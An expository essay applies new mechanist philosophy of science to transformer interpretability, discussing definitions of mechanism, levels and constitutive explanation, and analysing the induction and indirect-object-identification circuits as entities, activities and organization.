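# New mechanist philosophy of science applied to neural network interpretability

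## What is a mechanism, and what is inside a trained network?

The new mechanist philosophy took shape within the philosophy of science in the 1990s and early 2000s. Its proponents hold that scientists, especially in biology and neuroscience, explain a phenomenon by showing how organized parts and their activities produce it. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research whose practitioners try to work out how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs by examining and altering their internals. When these researchers report that a small set of components produces one of a language model's abilities, they are making the kind of claim the new mechanists set out to analyse. The two fields nevertheless developed separately. Philosophers began applying the mechanist account to neural networks in earnest only around 2024, and they have not settled how well it fits.

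### The philosophers' definitions

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers of science treated an explanation as an argument. On the covering-law model, defended by Carl Hempel and other logical empiricists, one explains an event by deducing it from laws and statements of prior conditions. But the model counts some deductions as explanations when they are not. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, recalls the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. One can deduce that he will not get pregnant from the fact that he takes the pills, but the pills do not explain why. Both deductions leave out the causal structure that produces the outcome.

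Carl Craver, James Tabery and Phyllis Illari's *Mechanisms in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) traces the mechanist alternative to programmes in the history and philosophy of science at Chicago and Pittsburgh in the 1970s. Philosophers from these programmes worked from case studies of how biologists test claims and judge explanations, and biologists often talk about mechanisms. For Descartes and Boyle in the seventeenth century, a mechanical explanation traced all change to bits of matter moving and touching. The new mechanists dropped this restriction. Their mechanisms may involve chance or feedback loops, may have parts scattered through the system, and need not be machines.

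Stuart Glennan arguably gave the first definition in 1996. He defined a mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through "the interaction of parts according to direct causal laws". Four years later Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up condition to a finishing one. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) described a structure that performs a function "in virtue of its component parts, component operations, and their organization", and whose coordinated working is responsible for one or more phenomena. By 2017 Glennan had moved to a minimal definition, meant to capture what the others share. It requires only entities, or parts, whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are "responsible for the phenomenon".

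| Definition | Parts | What the parts do | Organization | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glennan (1996) | parts of a complex system | interact | implicit in "complex system" | built in, through causal laws |
| Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) | entities | activities | explicit | required |
| Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) | component parts | operations | explicit | no mention, but the structure must perform a function |
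| Glennan (2017) | entities or parts | activities and interactions | explicit | absent by design |

Some of the differences are only in vocabulary. "Entity" and "activity" have become the usual words, and Bechtel's "operation" means much the same as "activity". The last column shows a substantive change. Several philosophers pointed out that some mechanisms work erratically or only once, and a definition that requires regular changes would exclude them. The minimal definition also omits Bechtel and Abrahamsen's function, since a mechanism may serve no purpose. Glennan's early view of parts was stricter than the later definitions. He required each part to be real and robust enough that one could in principle remove it and study its properties elsewhere. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver, Tabery and Illari suspect that this is too strong even for some biochemical mechanisms,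 whose parts form and disappear as the process runs.

Each loosening of the definition lets more things count as mechanisms, and critics such as John Dupré and James Woodward have asked whether anything is still excluded. In response, the encyclopedia entry lists several things that are not mechanisms. These include correlations, mere sequences (Wednesday follows Tuesday, but Tuesday doesn't produce it), and jigsaw puzzles, whose pieces are arranged in space but do nothing to one another. An idle object is not a mechanism either, because a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon.

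Machamer, Darden and Craver used chemical transmission between nerve cells as one of their examples of a mechanism. In the first half of the process, the release of transmitter, the phenomenon is that an electrical pulse reaches the end of a nerve cell and the cell releases a chemical into the narrow gap between it and the next cell. The entities include the cell membrane, protein channels in that membrane, calcium ions, and vesicles, which are tiny sacs full of transmitter. The pulse changes the voltage across the membrane, and the channels open. Calcium flows in and binds to a sensor protein on the vesicles, which then fuse with the membrane and release their contents into the gap. The activities are opening, flowing, binding and fusing.

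The organization is spatial, temporal and causal. The calcium channels sit very near the vesicles that are ready for release, so calcium reaches its sensor in a fraction of a millisecond. The steps happen in a fixed order, and each one triggers the next. If an experimenter removes the calcium from the surrounding fluid, the pulse still arrives but no longer triggers release.

Organization also separates a mechanism from a heap. The philosopher William Wimsatt called a whole an aggregate when its parts are interchangeable and their arrangement makes no difference. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the contrast with a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, and a mantle clock, which stops if someone swaps its parts around. Transmitter release also depends on how the parts are arranged. As Hochstein observes, a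 synapse would not work if someone swapped its ion channels with its transmitter molecules.

In 1984, Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation. An etiological explanation identifies the causes that brought a thing about, while a constitutive explanation describes the parts and activities that make up what the thing is doing. For a nerve cell, how its release sites developed is an etiological question, and how it releases transmitter is a constitutive one. Both kinds of explanation apply to neural networks. The training data and training procedure explain how a network came to have an ability, and the arrangement of its components explains how it exercises that ability. Researchers who look for circuits want constitutive explanations, which have also been the main focus of the new mechanists.

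### Levels, and the place of the explanation

Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* contains a diagram that has become the standard picture of a mechanism. The phenomenon is at the top, shown as a system *S* engaged in some behaviour ψ (psi). The parts, the *X*s, are below it, each engaged in an activity φ (phi), and dotted vertical lines show that these parts and activities lie within the system. For transmitter release, *S* is the nerve ending and ψ is turning an electrical pulse into a chemical signal. One *X* is the calcium channel, and its φ is opening.

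Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich later drew an equivalent picture that runs sideways. An input enters on one side, an output leaves on the other, and the parts and their activities are the causal steps in between. The same part can appear several times, doing different things at different stages, and the parts don't need precise locations. This picture is easier than the first to apply to a network, where a computation runs from input to output and the same component can act many times.

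The vertical picture gives the new mechanists their notion of levels. On Povich and Craver's account, *X*'s φ-ing is at a lower level than *S*'s ψ-ing if and only if *X* is a part of *S* and *X*'s φ-ing is a component in *S*'s ψ-ing. The same relation can hold further down and further up. The opening of a calcium channel is itself a phenomenon, and its mechanism involves charged stretches of the protein that shift when the voltage changes. Transmitter release is a component in the signalling between two cells, which may be a component in forming a memory. Levels in this sense are local, because they order the things inside one mechanism relative to one phenomenon. They don't determine whether a calcium channel is on the same level as some molecule in the liver. Size does not define them either, though a part cannot be larger than its whole.

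Bert Leuridan objects that the account may presuppose the notion of parthood it ought to explain, and James DiFrisco objects that it has no content beyond claims about what makes up what in particular cases. The second of Povich and Craver's conditions matters most, because a nerve ending contains many things that have nothing to do with release, and being inside it is not enough to make them part of the mechanism. Philosophers call the further relation constitutive relevance, and they have long disputed Craver's test for it, mutual manipulability.

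The new mechanists also disagree about what an explanation is. Craver takes an *ontic* view, on which the mechanism in the world is the explanation. On this view, the severed brake line and the drunk driver explain a car crash, rather than any description of them. Likewise, the channels, ions and vesicles explained transmitter release long before anyone had heard of them.

Bechtel holds the *epistemic* view. Hochstein quotes his complaint that "mechanisms do not explain themselves". An explanation answers somebody's question and can be right or wrong, good or bad, while a nerve ending cannot. So the explanation must be a representation of the mechanism, such as a model, diagram or description, that one person produces and another can use. Craver and his allies answer that a model is good only if it picks out the right mechanism, so the standard of success still lies in the world.

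That reply is sound, but Bechtel's side can accept it. Both camps agree that a good representation must be faithful to the mechanism, and part of their remaining disagreement is about which of the two to call an "explanation". The more substantive part is about whether an explanation has to be understandable to someone. If an explanation is a representation for somebody, a complete and accurate description that no one can follow is a poor explanation, whereas if the explanation is the mechanism itself, it doesn't matter whether anyone understands it. Biologists seldom have to choose between these views because they never have the complete description, but researchers who study neural networks do have it, in the form of a file of numbers.

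### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks that interpretability researchers now study are transformers, a design from 2017 that underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Like any neural network, a transformer is a long sequence of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear functions in between. A *layer* is one stage of this sequence. The numbers the network multiplies by are its *weights*, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The intermediate results of the calculation are its *activations*, which differ from input to input. A *neuron* is a unit that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. In the original transformer, this function turned every negative total into zero.

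A transformer language model receives text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers for each token and has 12 layers. Every layer then calculates something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

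$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part of the layer has added its output. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) The stream at any point therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier components have added. Researchers rely heavily on this fact because it lets them attribute separate contributions to separate components. Although the stream is a sum, it differs from a sandpile because each component calculates its contribution from what the earlier ones have put into the stream, so changing their order would change nearly all of the terms.

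The two terms in the equation do different work. The attention part consists of several *attention heads* side by side, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, and heads are the units that move information from one token position to another. For each position a head calculates three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The match between the query at one position and the key at another fixes how much the first position draws from the second:

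$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The head averages the values using those weights, converts the result back to the format of the residual stream, and adds it in. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block contains the neurons. It expands each position's vector separately onto a larger set of neurons, applies the nonlinear function, and compresses the result.

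Researchers first studied neurons, the most obvious parts of a network, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what any one of them contributes. Researchers therefore turned to *features*. A feature is usually defined as a direction in activation space that represents one property, such as the language of the text or a tone of praise. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation vector onto that direction. Some representations do not lie along straight lines, so Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it.

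A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network's computation that, according to the researchers who describe it, carries out a specified behaviour. Its nodes are components such as heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the paths along which one node's output feeds into another. The textbook case is the induction circuit, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Given the text A B C A B, the circuit makes the model predict C in two steps. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C now holds information about B. In the second layer, an "induction head" at the last B matches that B to the information stored at C, attends to that position, and raises the probability of C as the next token.

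Catherine Olsson and colleagues extended the finding to larger models in 2022 and linked induction heads to language models' ability to pick up patterns from the text they are given. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues report that the mechanism grows more complicated in models with more layers and MLPs, but at its core it still finds a match with an earlier stretch of text and retrieves what followed it.

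Two kinds of experiment support most claims of this sort. *Ablation* means removing a component's contribution. The experimenter lets the network run as usual but replaces the component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and sees whether the behaviour suffers. *Activation patching* means replacing the activation with the one that the same component produced on a different input. One might run a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", save the activation of one head, and then insert it while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that head carries some of the information that sets the two sentences apart. The same measure serves for both:

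$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $S$ the component or set of components, $\tilde{h}_S$ the replacement activation, and $M$ a score for the behaviour, often the margin by which the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. A large $s_S$ means that the behaviour depends on $S$, at least relative to the replacement. Replacing the activation with zero tests whether the component's output matters at all, while replacing it with an activation from a second sentence tests only whether the difference between the two sentences passes through the component. A variant called path patching alters a single connection between two components, so it can test the edges of a circuit as well as its nodes.

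Neuroscientists use similar methods, such as knocking out genes, silencing brain regions and switching neurons on with light. But they cannot stop a brain at a chosen instant, read the state of every cell, replace one value, and run the same moment again, as researchers routinely do with an artificial network.

Researchers can have such complete access to a network without understanding it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that an entire language model could be written as one enormous composite function, and that the formula would be useless for explaining why the model does what it does in a given case. They call it the Redescription Fallacy to settle questions about causal mechanisms by restating what a model does, for example as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication. The new mechanists similarly complain that the gas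 law states that gases expand when heated but not why. However, the gas law leaves out molecules, whereas the composite function contains every weight. On Bechtel's view, the function's problem is that it gives no one any understanding. A defender of the ontic view would have to say that the explanation is already there, and that researchers do not know which parts of it matter for which behaviour.

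### How the two fields met

The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from engineers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit it to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in the online journal *Distill* from March 2020 to April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish his group's work from saliency methods for image classifiers, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Most interpretability work then used these methods, but doubts about them were growing. In the thread's first post, the researchers aimed instead to "understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

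An explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability followed in 2021, after several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic and from images to language. Elhage and colleagues described the work as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers". They took software as their model, comparing the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect the technical sense of "mechanistic" to causal modelling, where a mechanism is a function from some variables, the causes, to others, the effects. This notion is less demanding than Machamer, Darden and Craver's, because a single function from cause to effect has no organized parts. Many such functions must be composed in a particular arrangement to form anything like their mechanism.

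Meanwhile, people began to use the name in different ways. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016, and had their own workshop from 2018. The newcomers, many of whom came from the AI safety community and published on blogs and forums, often did not know that work. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of the name. The strictest covers only research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any inspection of a network's internals. Some people use the name for work by members of a certain community, and others for interpretability research in general. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives probing as an example of the name's unclear boundaries. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to read some property off a network's activations. The method is older than the name, but many now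 class it as mechanistic. Only the strictest meaning comes near what the philosophers have in mind.

The philosophers drew on artificial intelligence from the beginning. They took the idea of nested, nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions within parts are stronger than interactions between them, from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Their case studies, though, came from biology and neuroscience, and discussion of trained networks came late. In May 2024 Millière and Buckner set out the mechanist account, drawing on Machamer, Darden and Craver, and suggested that mechanistic interpretability, in a broad sense, is the search for mechanistic explanations of what deep networks do. They added that people often use the phrase more narrowly, for one set of assumptions and intervention methods. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued the same year that the field seeks mechanistic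 explanations in the philosophers' sense.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes that claim as its starting point and draws advice from it. One piece of its advice is that interpretability researchers need not expect a single correct level at which to describe a network, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these is the real mechanism.

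Engineers have since moved towards the philosophers' wording. In their survey, Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organization of a model's activations, of its representational units or of the transformations it applies, which "together produce a particular model behaviour". This is close to the definition Machamer, Darden and Craver gave in 2000, except that they require a mechanism to have both entities and activities, while the survey joins its items with "or". The survey also describes circuits in two ways that match the split between Craver and Bechtel. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's own computation, and it can also serve as a description of the mechanism. It can be false only in the second sense, where it is a claim about the network rather than a part of it.

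## What are the entities, activities and organization in a neural network?

If a circuit is a mechanism in the philosophers' sense, one should be able to identify its entities, what each of them does, and how their arrangement produces the phenomenon. The induction circuit is the simplest one to try. A circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names, which researchers mapped in 2022, is a harder test because it has many more parts. Both fit the definition well if one takes attention heads to be the entities. Most of the difficulties concern whether heads are the right choice.

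### The induction circuit

The phenomenon is a kind of repetition, in which a model that has seen "Harry Potter" earlier in a text becomes more likely to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". The circuit's two parts are a previous-token head and, in a later layer, an induction head. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates two things that every head does, which helps explain why the induction head needs the previous-token head.

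Write $x_i$ for the vector in the residual stream at position $i$. A head's weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn that vector into a query, a key and a value, and $W_O$ turns the head's result back into the format of the stream. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and the vector it writes at position $i$, are

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

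The matrices work in pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it writes, given where it attends.

A head in the first layer can read little except the tokens themselves. At the position of "Potter", the stream contains "Potter" but no information that "Harry" came just before. A first-layer head can therefore match the new "Harry" to the old one, but it cannot find the word that followed. The previous-token head writes information about "Harry" into the stream at "Potter". The induction head calculates its keys from this updated stream, so its key for "Potter" matches the query from the new "Harry". The induction head's $W_{OV}$, which roughly copies its input, then raises the probability of "Potter".

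Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. In Q-composition it enters the queries, and in V-composition the values. They measure how strongly a head $h_1$ feeds the keys of a later head $h_2$ with a composition score:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

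The double bars with an F stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator grows when $h_2$ reads from the directions $h_1$ writes to, and the denominator removes the effect of large weights. The version for queries replaces $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ with its transpose, and the version for values replaces it with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$.

If $h_1$ could write along only one direction of the stream, and the keys of $h_2$ depended on only one direction, the score would be the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they lie at right angles. Real heads read and write along many directions, and the score combines all the overlaps. Two randomly oriented matrices in a stream of 768 dimensions would score about 0.036 (one divided by the square root of 768), so Elhage and colleagues subtract the typical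 score for random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs of heads in their model score well below that typical value. A web forum post, *formalizing composition*, adds that any such measure should not depend on which axes one picks among directions that a matrix stretches equally, a condition the Frobenius norm meets.

The score depends only on the weights, not on any input text. It measures one head's capacity to influence another, but not whether that influence matters on a particular sentence.

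In a two-layer model without MLPs, the first published scores showed composition only between the keys of several second-layer heads and a single previous-token head. The researchers later found a mistake in their code, which had rearranged a product of matrices in a way that preserves some quantities but not the Frobenius norm. The resulting number happened to be sensitive mainly to induction. The corrected scores still show the link to the previous-token head, but they also show that two of the induction heads depend on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The textbook circuit, in which one head feeds another, is therefore a minimal version, and even this very small network contains a somewhat richer one.

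Other evidence for the basic account doesn't depend on the faulty score. Elhage and colleagues checked whether each induction head's weights favour matching a token with itself and raising the probability of the token attended to. All the induction heads were at the extreme end of both measures. The heads also worked on sequences of random tokens repeated several times, which are unlike anything in the training data.

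This kind of weight analysis was too hard for larger models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying). This definition specifies a function that different constructions can perform. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second construction in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the new "Harry" to the old one and copies the old one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to whatever is there. The first construction stores information at "Potter" about what came before it, whereas the second stores the old "Harry"'s position at the new "Harry". The phenomenon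 is the same and both constructions use two heads, but the activities and the organization differ, so on Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition these are two mechanisms.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) loosens the definition of induction heads further, identifying them through prefix matching alone. It cites a 2023 result by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads one by one, starting with those that copy least, and found that the model's total capacity to copy fell almost linearly from the start. Nearly all heads therefore seem to copy. If so, prefix matching is the only one of the two original activities that distinguishes induction heads from other heads.

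### Choosing between two names

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small does this task, which they named indirect object identification. They tested the model on 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and it scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of them. They attributed most of the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

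Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write a signal that encodes its position. Previous-token heads and induction heads produce much the same signal by a longer route. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" into the next position, that of "went", and induction heads at the second "John" use this information to attend to "went".

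At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and carry these signals into the queries of the name-mover heads, which raise the probability of whichever name they attend to. The S-inhibition signal lowers the name movers' attention to "John". Because a head's attention weights sum to one, more of it goes to "Mary", so none of the earlier heads has to identify Mary as the answer.

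Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, taking the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They then examined each group of heads separately. The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. When given a name, they copied it to the output over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. When the researchers patched the paths from the S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

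They also tested what the S-inhibition heads transmit. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, some with random names in the same places, and some with the two names in the first clause swapped. Normally the model favours the right name by a margin of 3.55, measured in logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Random names reduced the margin to 2.45, so the identity of the repeated name matters somewhat. Inverting the information about position brought it to −0.99, so that the model now preferred "John", and inverting both brought it to −3.16. The results fit a simple formula, with a mean error of 7% of the normal margin:

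$$\text{margin} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 if the signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The heads mostly pass along a pointer to where the repeated name appeared, and to a lesser extent the name itself. Wang and colleagues could not say exactly how the network encodes the pointer, but it seems to depend on the distance between the two Johns, because adding words at the front of the sentence made no difference.

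The table describes both circuits in the mechanists' terms. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

| Circuit | Entities | Activities | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | previous-token head | attends one position back and writes what it finds | first layer, every position; feeds the keys of the induction heads |
| Induction | induction heads | match the present token to that record, attend to the token that followed, copy it | second layer, at the repeated token; feed the output |
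| Two names | duplicate-token heads 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend to the first "John" and write its position | layers 0 and 3, at the second "John"; feed the S-inhibition heads |
| Two names | previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" one position on | layers 2 and 4, at "went"; feed the keys of the induction heads |
| Two names | induction heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | attend to "went" and write the position of the first "John" | layers 5 and 6, at the second "John"; feed the S-inhibition heads |
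| Two names | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | attend to the second "John" and pass on its signals | layers 7 and 8, at "to"; feed the queries of the name movers |
| Two names | name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and raise its probability | layers 9 and 10, at "to"; feed the output |
| Two names | negative name movers 10.7, 11.10 | attend to names and lower their probability | layers 10 and 11, at "to"; feed the output |
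| Two names | backup name movers 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | mostly copy names, chiefly when the name movers are missing | layers 9 to 11, at "to"; feed the output |

The last column includes all three kinds of organization in the definition. Token positions correspond to spatial arrangement, and layers correspond to temporal order, since a head can only feed heads in later layers. The causal arrangement is determined by which of a later head's three inputs (query, key or value) an earlier head affects. If the S-inhibition heads' output went into the name movers' values instead of their queries, the same parts would form a different mechanism.

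Two of the classes are awkward for a mechanist account. The negative name movers work against the phenomenon, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they protect the model from being confidently wrong. Most of the backup heads do little name-moving until an experimenter disables the regular name movers, so whether their activity is part of the mechanism depends on how one tests for membership.

The circuit also contains no MLPs. Wang and colleagues did not look for them, because only attention heads move information between positions. But when they disabled every MLP after the first, the model scored the wrong name 1.1 higher than the right one. A complete account of the entities would have to include some MLPs or justify treating them as background.

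Wang and colleagues also looked in GPT-2 small for the second construction of an induction head, which shifts an address in the query, but found no significant effect of that kind in this task. So far, the evidence here supports only the previous-token construction, although the model may use the other one elsewhere.

### Is the entity a head or a feature?

Wang and colleagues note that their circuits are coarser than those in the earlier work on image models, where the nodes were features. Researchers still use both approaches. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines learned features but returns to GPT-2 small and the two-name task, partly because the results can be compared with the known circuit.

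Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the mechanists' vocabulary to deep networks in general. Rabiza's entities include neurons, connections, filters, circuits and features, and the activities include activation, convolution and error minimization. The list shows that networks have both entities and activities, but it is too broad to determine which things are parts of a given mechanism. It includes circuits alongside the neurons that make them up. It also includes error minimization, which happens only during training and so belongs in the etiological explanation of a circuit, not the constitutive one.

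There is a good case for counting attention heads as entities. Each head has its own weights, runs independently of the other heads in its layer, and adds its own vector to the residual stream. Researchers can disable one head without intervening on anything else. The heads in the two-name circuit also behave similarly on other inputs. On random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 0.1 and 3.0 are among the three heads that attend most to earlier copies of the current token. This is reasonable evidence that Wang and colleagues did not invent these parts to suit their task.

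The boundary around a head also affects what the model can do. Elhage and colleagues describe a "bug" in one-layer models. Suppose a head has learned that "keep ... in" should continue with "mind" and "keep ... at" with "bay". It attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", but what it writes depends only on "keep". It therefore makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely in each case, which also favors "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". This error occurs because both phrases pass through one head, and it wouldn't occur if they had separate mechanisms.

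He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue against treating heads as the units of attention. They observe that some heads do several unrelated things and that no one can describe what most heads do, citing an attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 that failed for more than 90% of them. They suggest that the true units lie in superposition across heads, as features do across neurons, so that one head may contain several units and one unit may span several heads.

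They looked for such units by training a substitute for each attention layer to match the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the substitute has about 6,000 heads per layer instead of 12. Each head can write along only one direction of the stream, and at most 64 are active at any token. Many of the resulting units do narrower versions of familiar jobs, such as induction only for last names, only in Italian, or only after "and" or "with".

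One unit performs induction for the word "you" and is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7 of the original model. Both heads perform induction on a wider range of text. About a quarter of all the units are spread over more than one original head.

He and colleagues found finer structure in arithmetic too. To compute "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, has to bring the first number to the final position. In the substitute, three units do this together. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers whose last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers whose last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 activates all three. This is an attractive mechanistic description, with distinct parts, a clear activity for each, and a result that none of them could produce alone.

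However, part of this result follows from the design. A substitute that allows thousands of heads with one output direction each will yield narrow units, whether or not the original network has any. The finding that some units spread over several heads is better evidence, because nothing in the design requires it. But by the same count, about three-quarters of the units do not spread in this way, and He and colleagues ask why induction should be among the jobs that a single head usually does. Their units also share query and key weights in groups of 64, so the substitute retains something like the original heads. As with all such methods, a description of the substitute may also not be true of the original network.

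*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a different kind of evidence that heads overlap. In its experiments, the second-layer heads' attention to the correct token levels off at about 0.8 out of 1. Sharpening one head's attention while leaving the others running often made overall performance worse, so the heads appear to have adjusted to one another's imperfect attention. The paper presents this result as preliminary, and it could have explanations other than superposition, but it counts against treating each head as a part whose contribution can be described on its own.

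### Is a feature a thing, a state or an activity?

Williams and colleagues point out that people use "feature" for two things that philosophers of mind distinguish. The *content* of a representation is what it is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Its *vehicle* is whatever inside the system carries that content, such as a direction in activation space. Only the vehicle could be an entity in the network's mechanism, since the bridge is not part of the network.

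A direction is an odd entity, because it exists whether or not the network is running and never does anything. The input affects only how far the stream at a given position points along it. An active feature therefore looks like a state of the stream, much as voltage is a state of a nerve cell's membrane. Voltage strongly affects transmitter release because calcium channels respond to it, but the entity is the membrane. The pointer in the two-name circuit works similarly. S-inhibition heads put the stream at "to" into a certain state, and the name movers respond to it.

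In many recent circuits, though, the nodes called features are more than directions. Each also has a small calculation that determines when it is active and a vector that it then contributes. This makes it closer to an artificial neuron, which is an entity with an activity, than to a state. To avoid confusion, He and colleagues call the things that move information "attention units" and the directions they read and write "features". If others adopted these names, part of the dispute over whether heads or features are the entities would disappear, since a feature in this sense is not an alternative to a head. The remaining choice would be between heads and attention units, both of which do something.

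Machamer, Darden and Craver hold that every activity needs an entity that engages in it. So even if a feature is an activity, such as the network's detecting "you", some entity must do the detecting, and that entity will again be a head, some neurons or a unit.

Similar reasoning applies to subspaces and edges. A subspace of the residual stream is a set of directions that some heads write into and others read from. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no preferred axes, so one could rotate it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model does. One can therefore pick out a subspace only by saying which components use it. Since all components write their output into the same stream rather than along separate wires, an edge between two heads exists to the extent that the later head reads the directions the earlier one writes into.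 The composition score measures this extent.

Edges between components belong to a network's organization. Physiologists don't count the closeness of calcium channels to vesicles as another part of the mechanism for transmitter release, and overlap between subspaces plays the same role in a network. Two heads that write into non-overlapping subspaces can run side by side without affecting each other's signals. Being able to patch a single edge doesn't make it a component, since a physiologist can also move a channel away from a vesicle without discovering a new entity.

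V-composition is harder to classify. When one head moves information and a second head moves the result again, the pair behaves like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose $W_{OV}$ is the product of their $W_{OV}$ matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so virtual heads could greatly outnumber ordinary ones, though they had little effect in the two-layer model. In the mechanists' terms, a virtual head is best seen as a small mechanism, one level above the two heads that are its parts. The definition also allows it to be an entity in a larger circuit.

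### Is adding vectors an activity?

For Machamer, Darden and Craver, activities are what produces change. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the stream at a definite layer and position, and later components behave differently as a result. That seems enough to make the addition an activity, if one accepts that calculations can be activities, which critics of mechanism in abstract systems do not. But the stream does not perform the addition in any interesting sense. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel and note that it does no processing of its own. The natural reading is that the attention head is the entity and *writing* is its activity. Addition is then the way in which the results of many heads combine.

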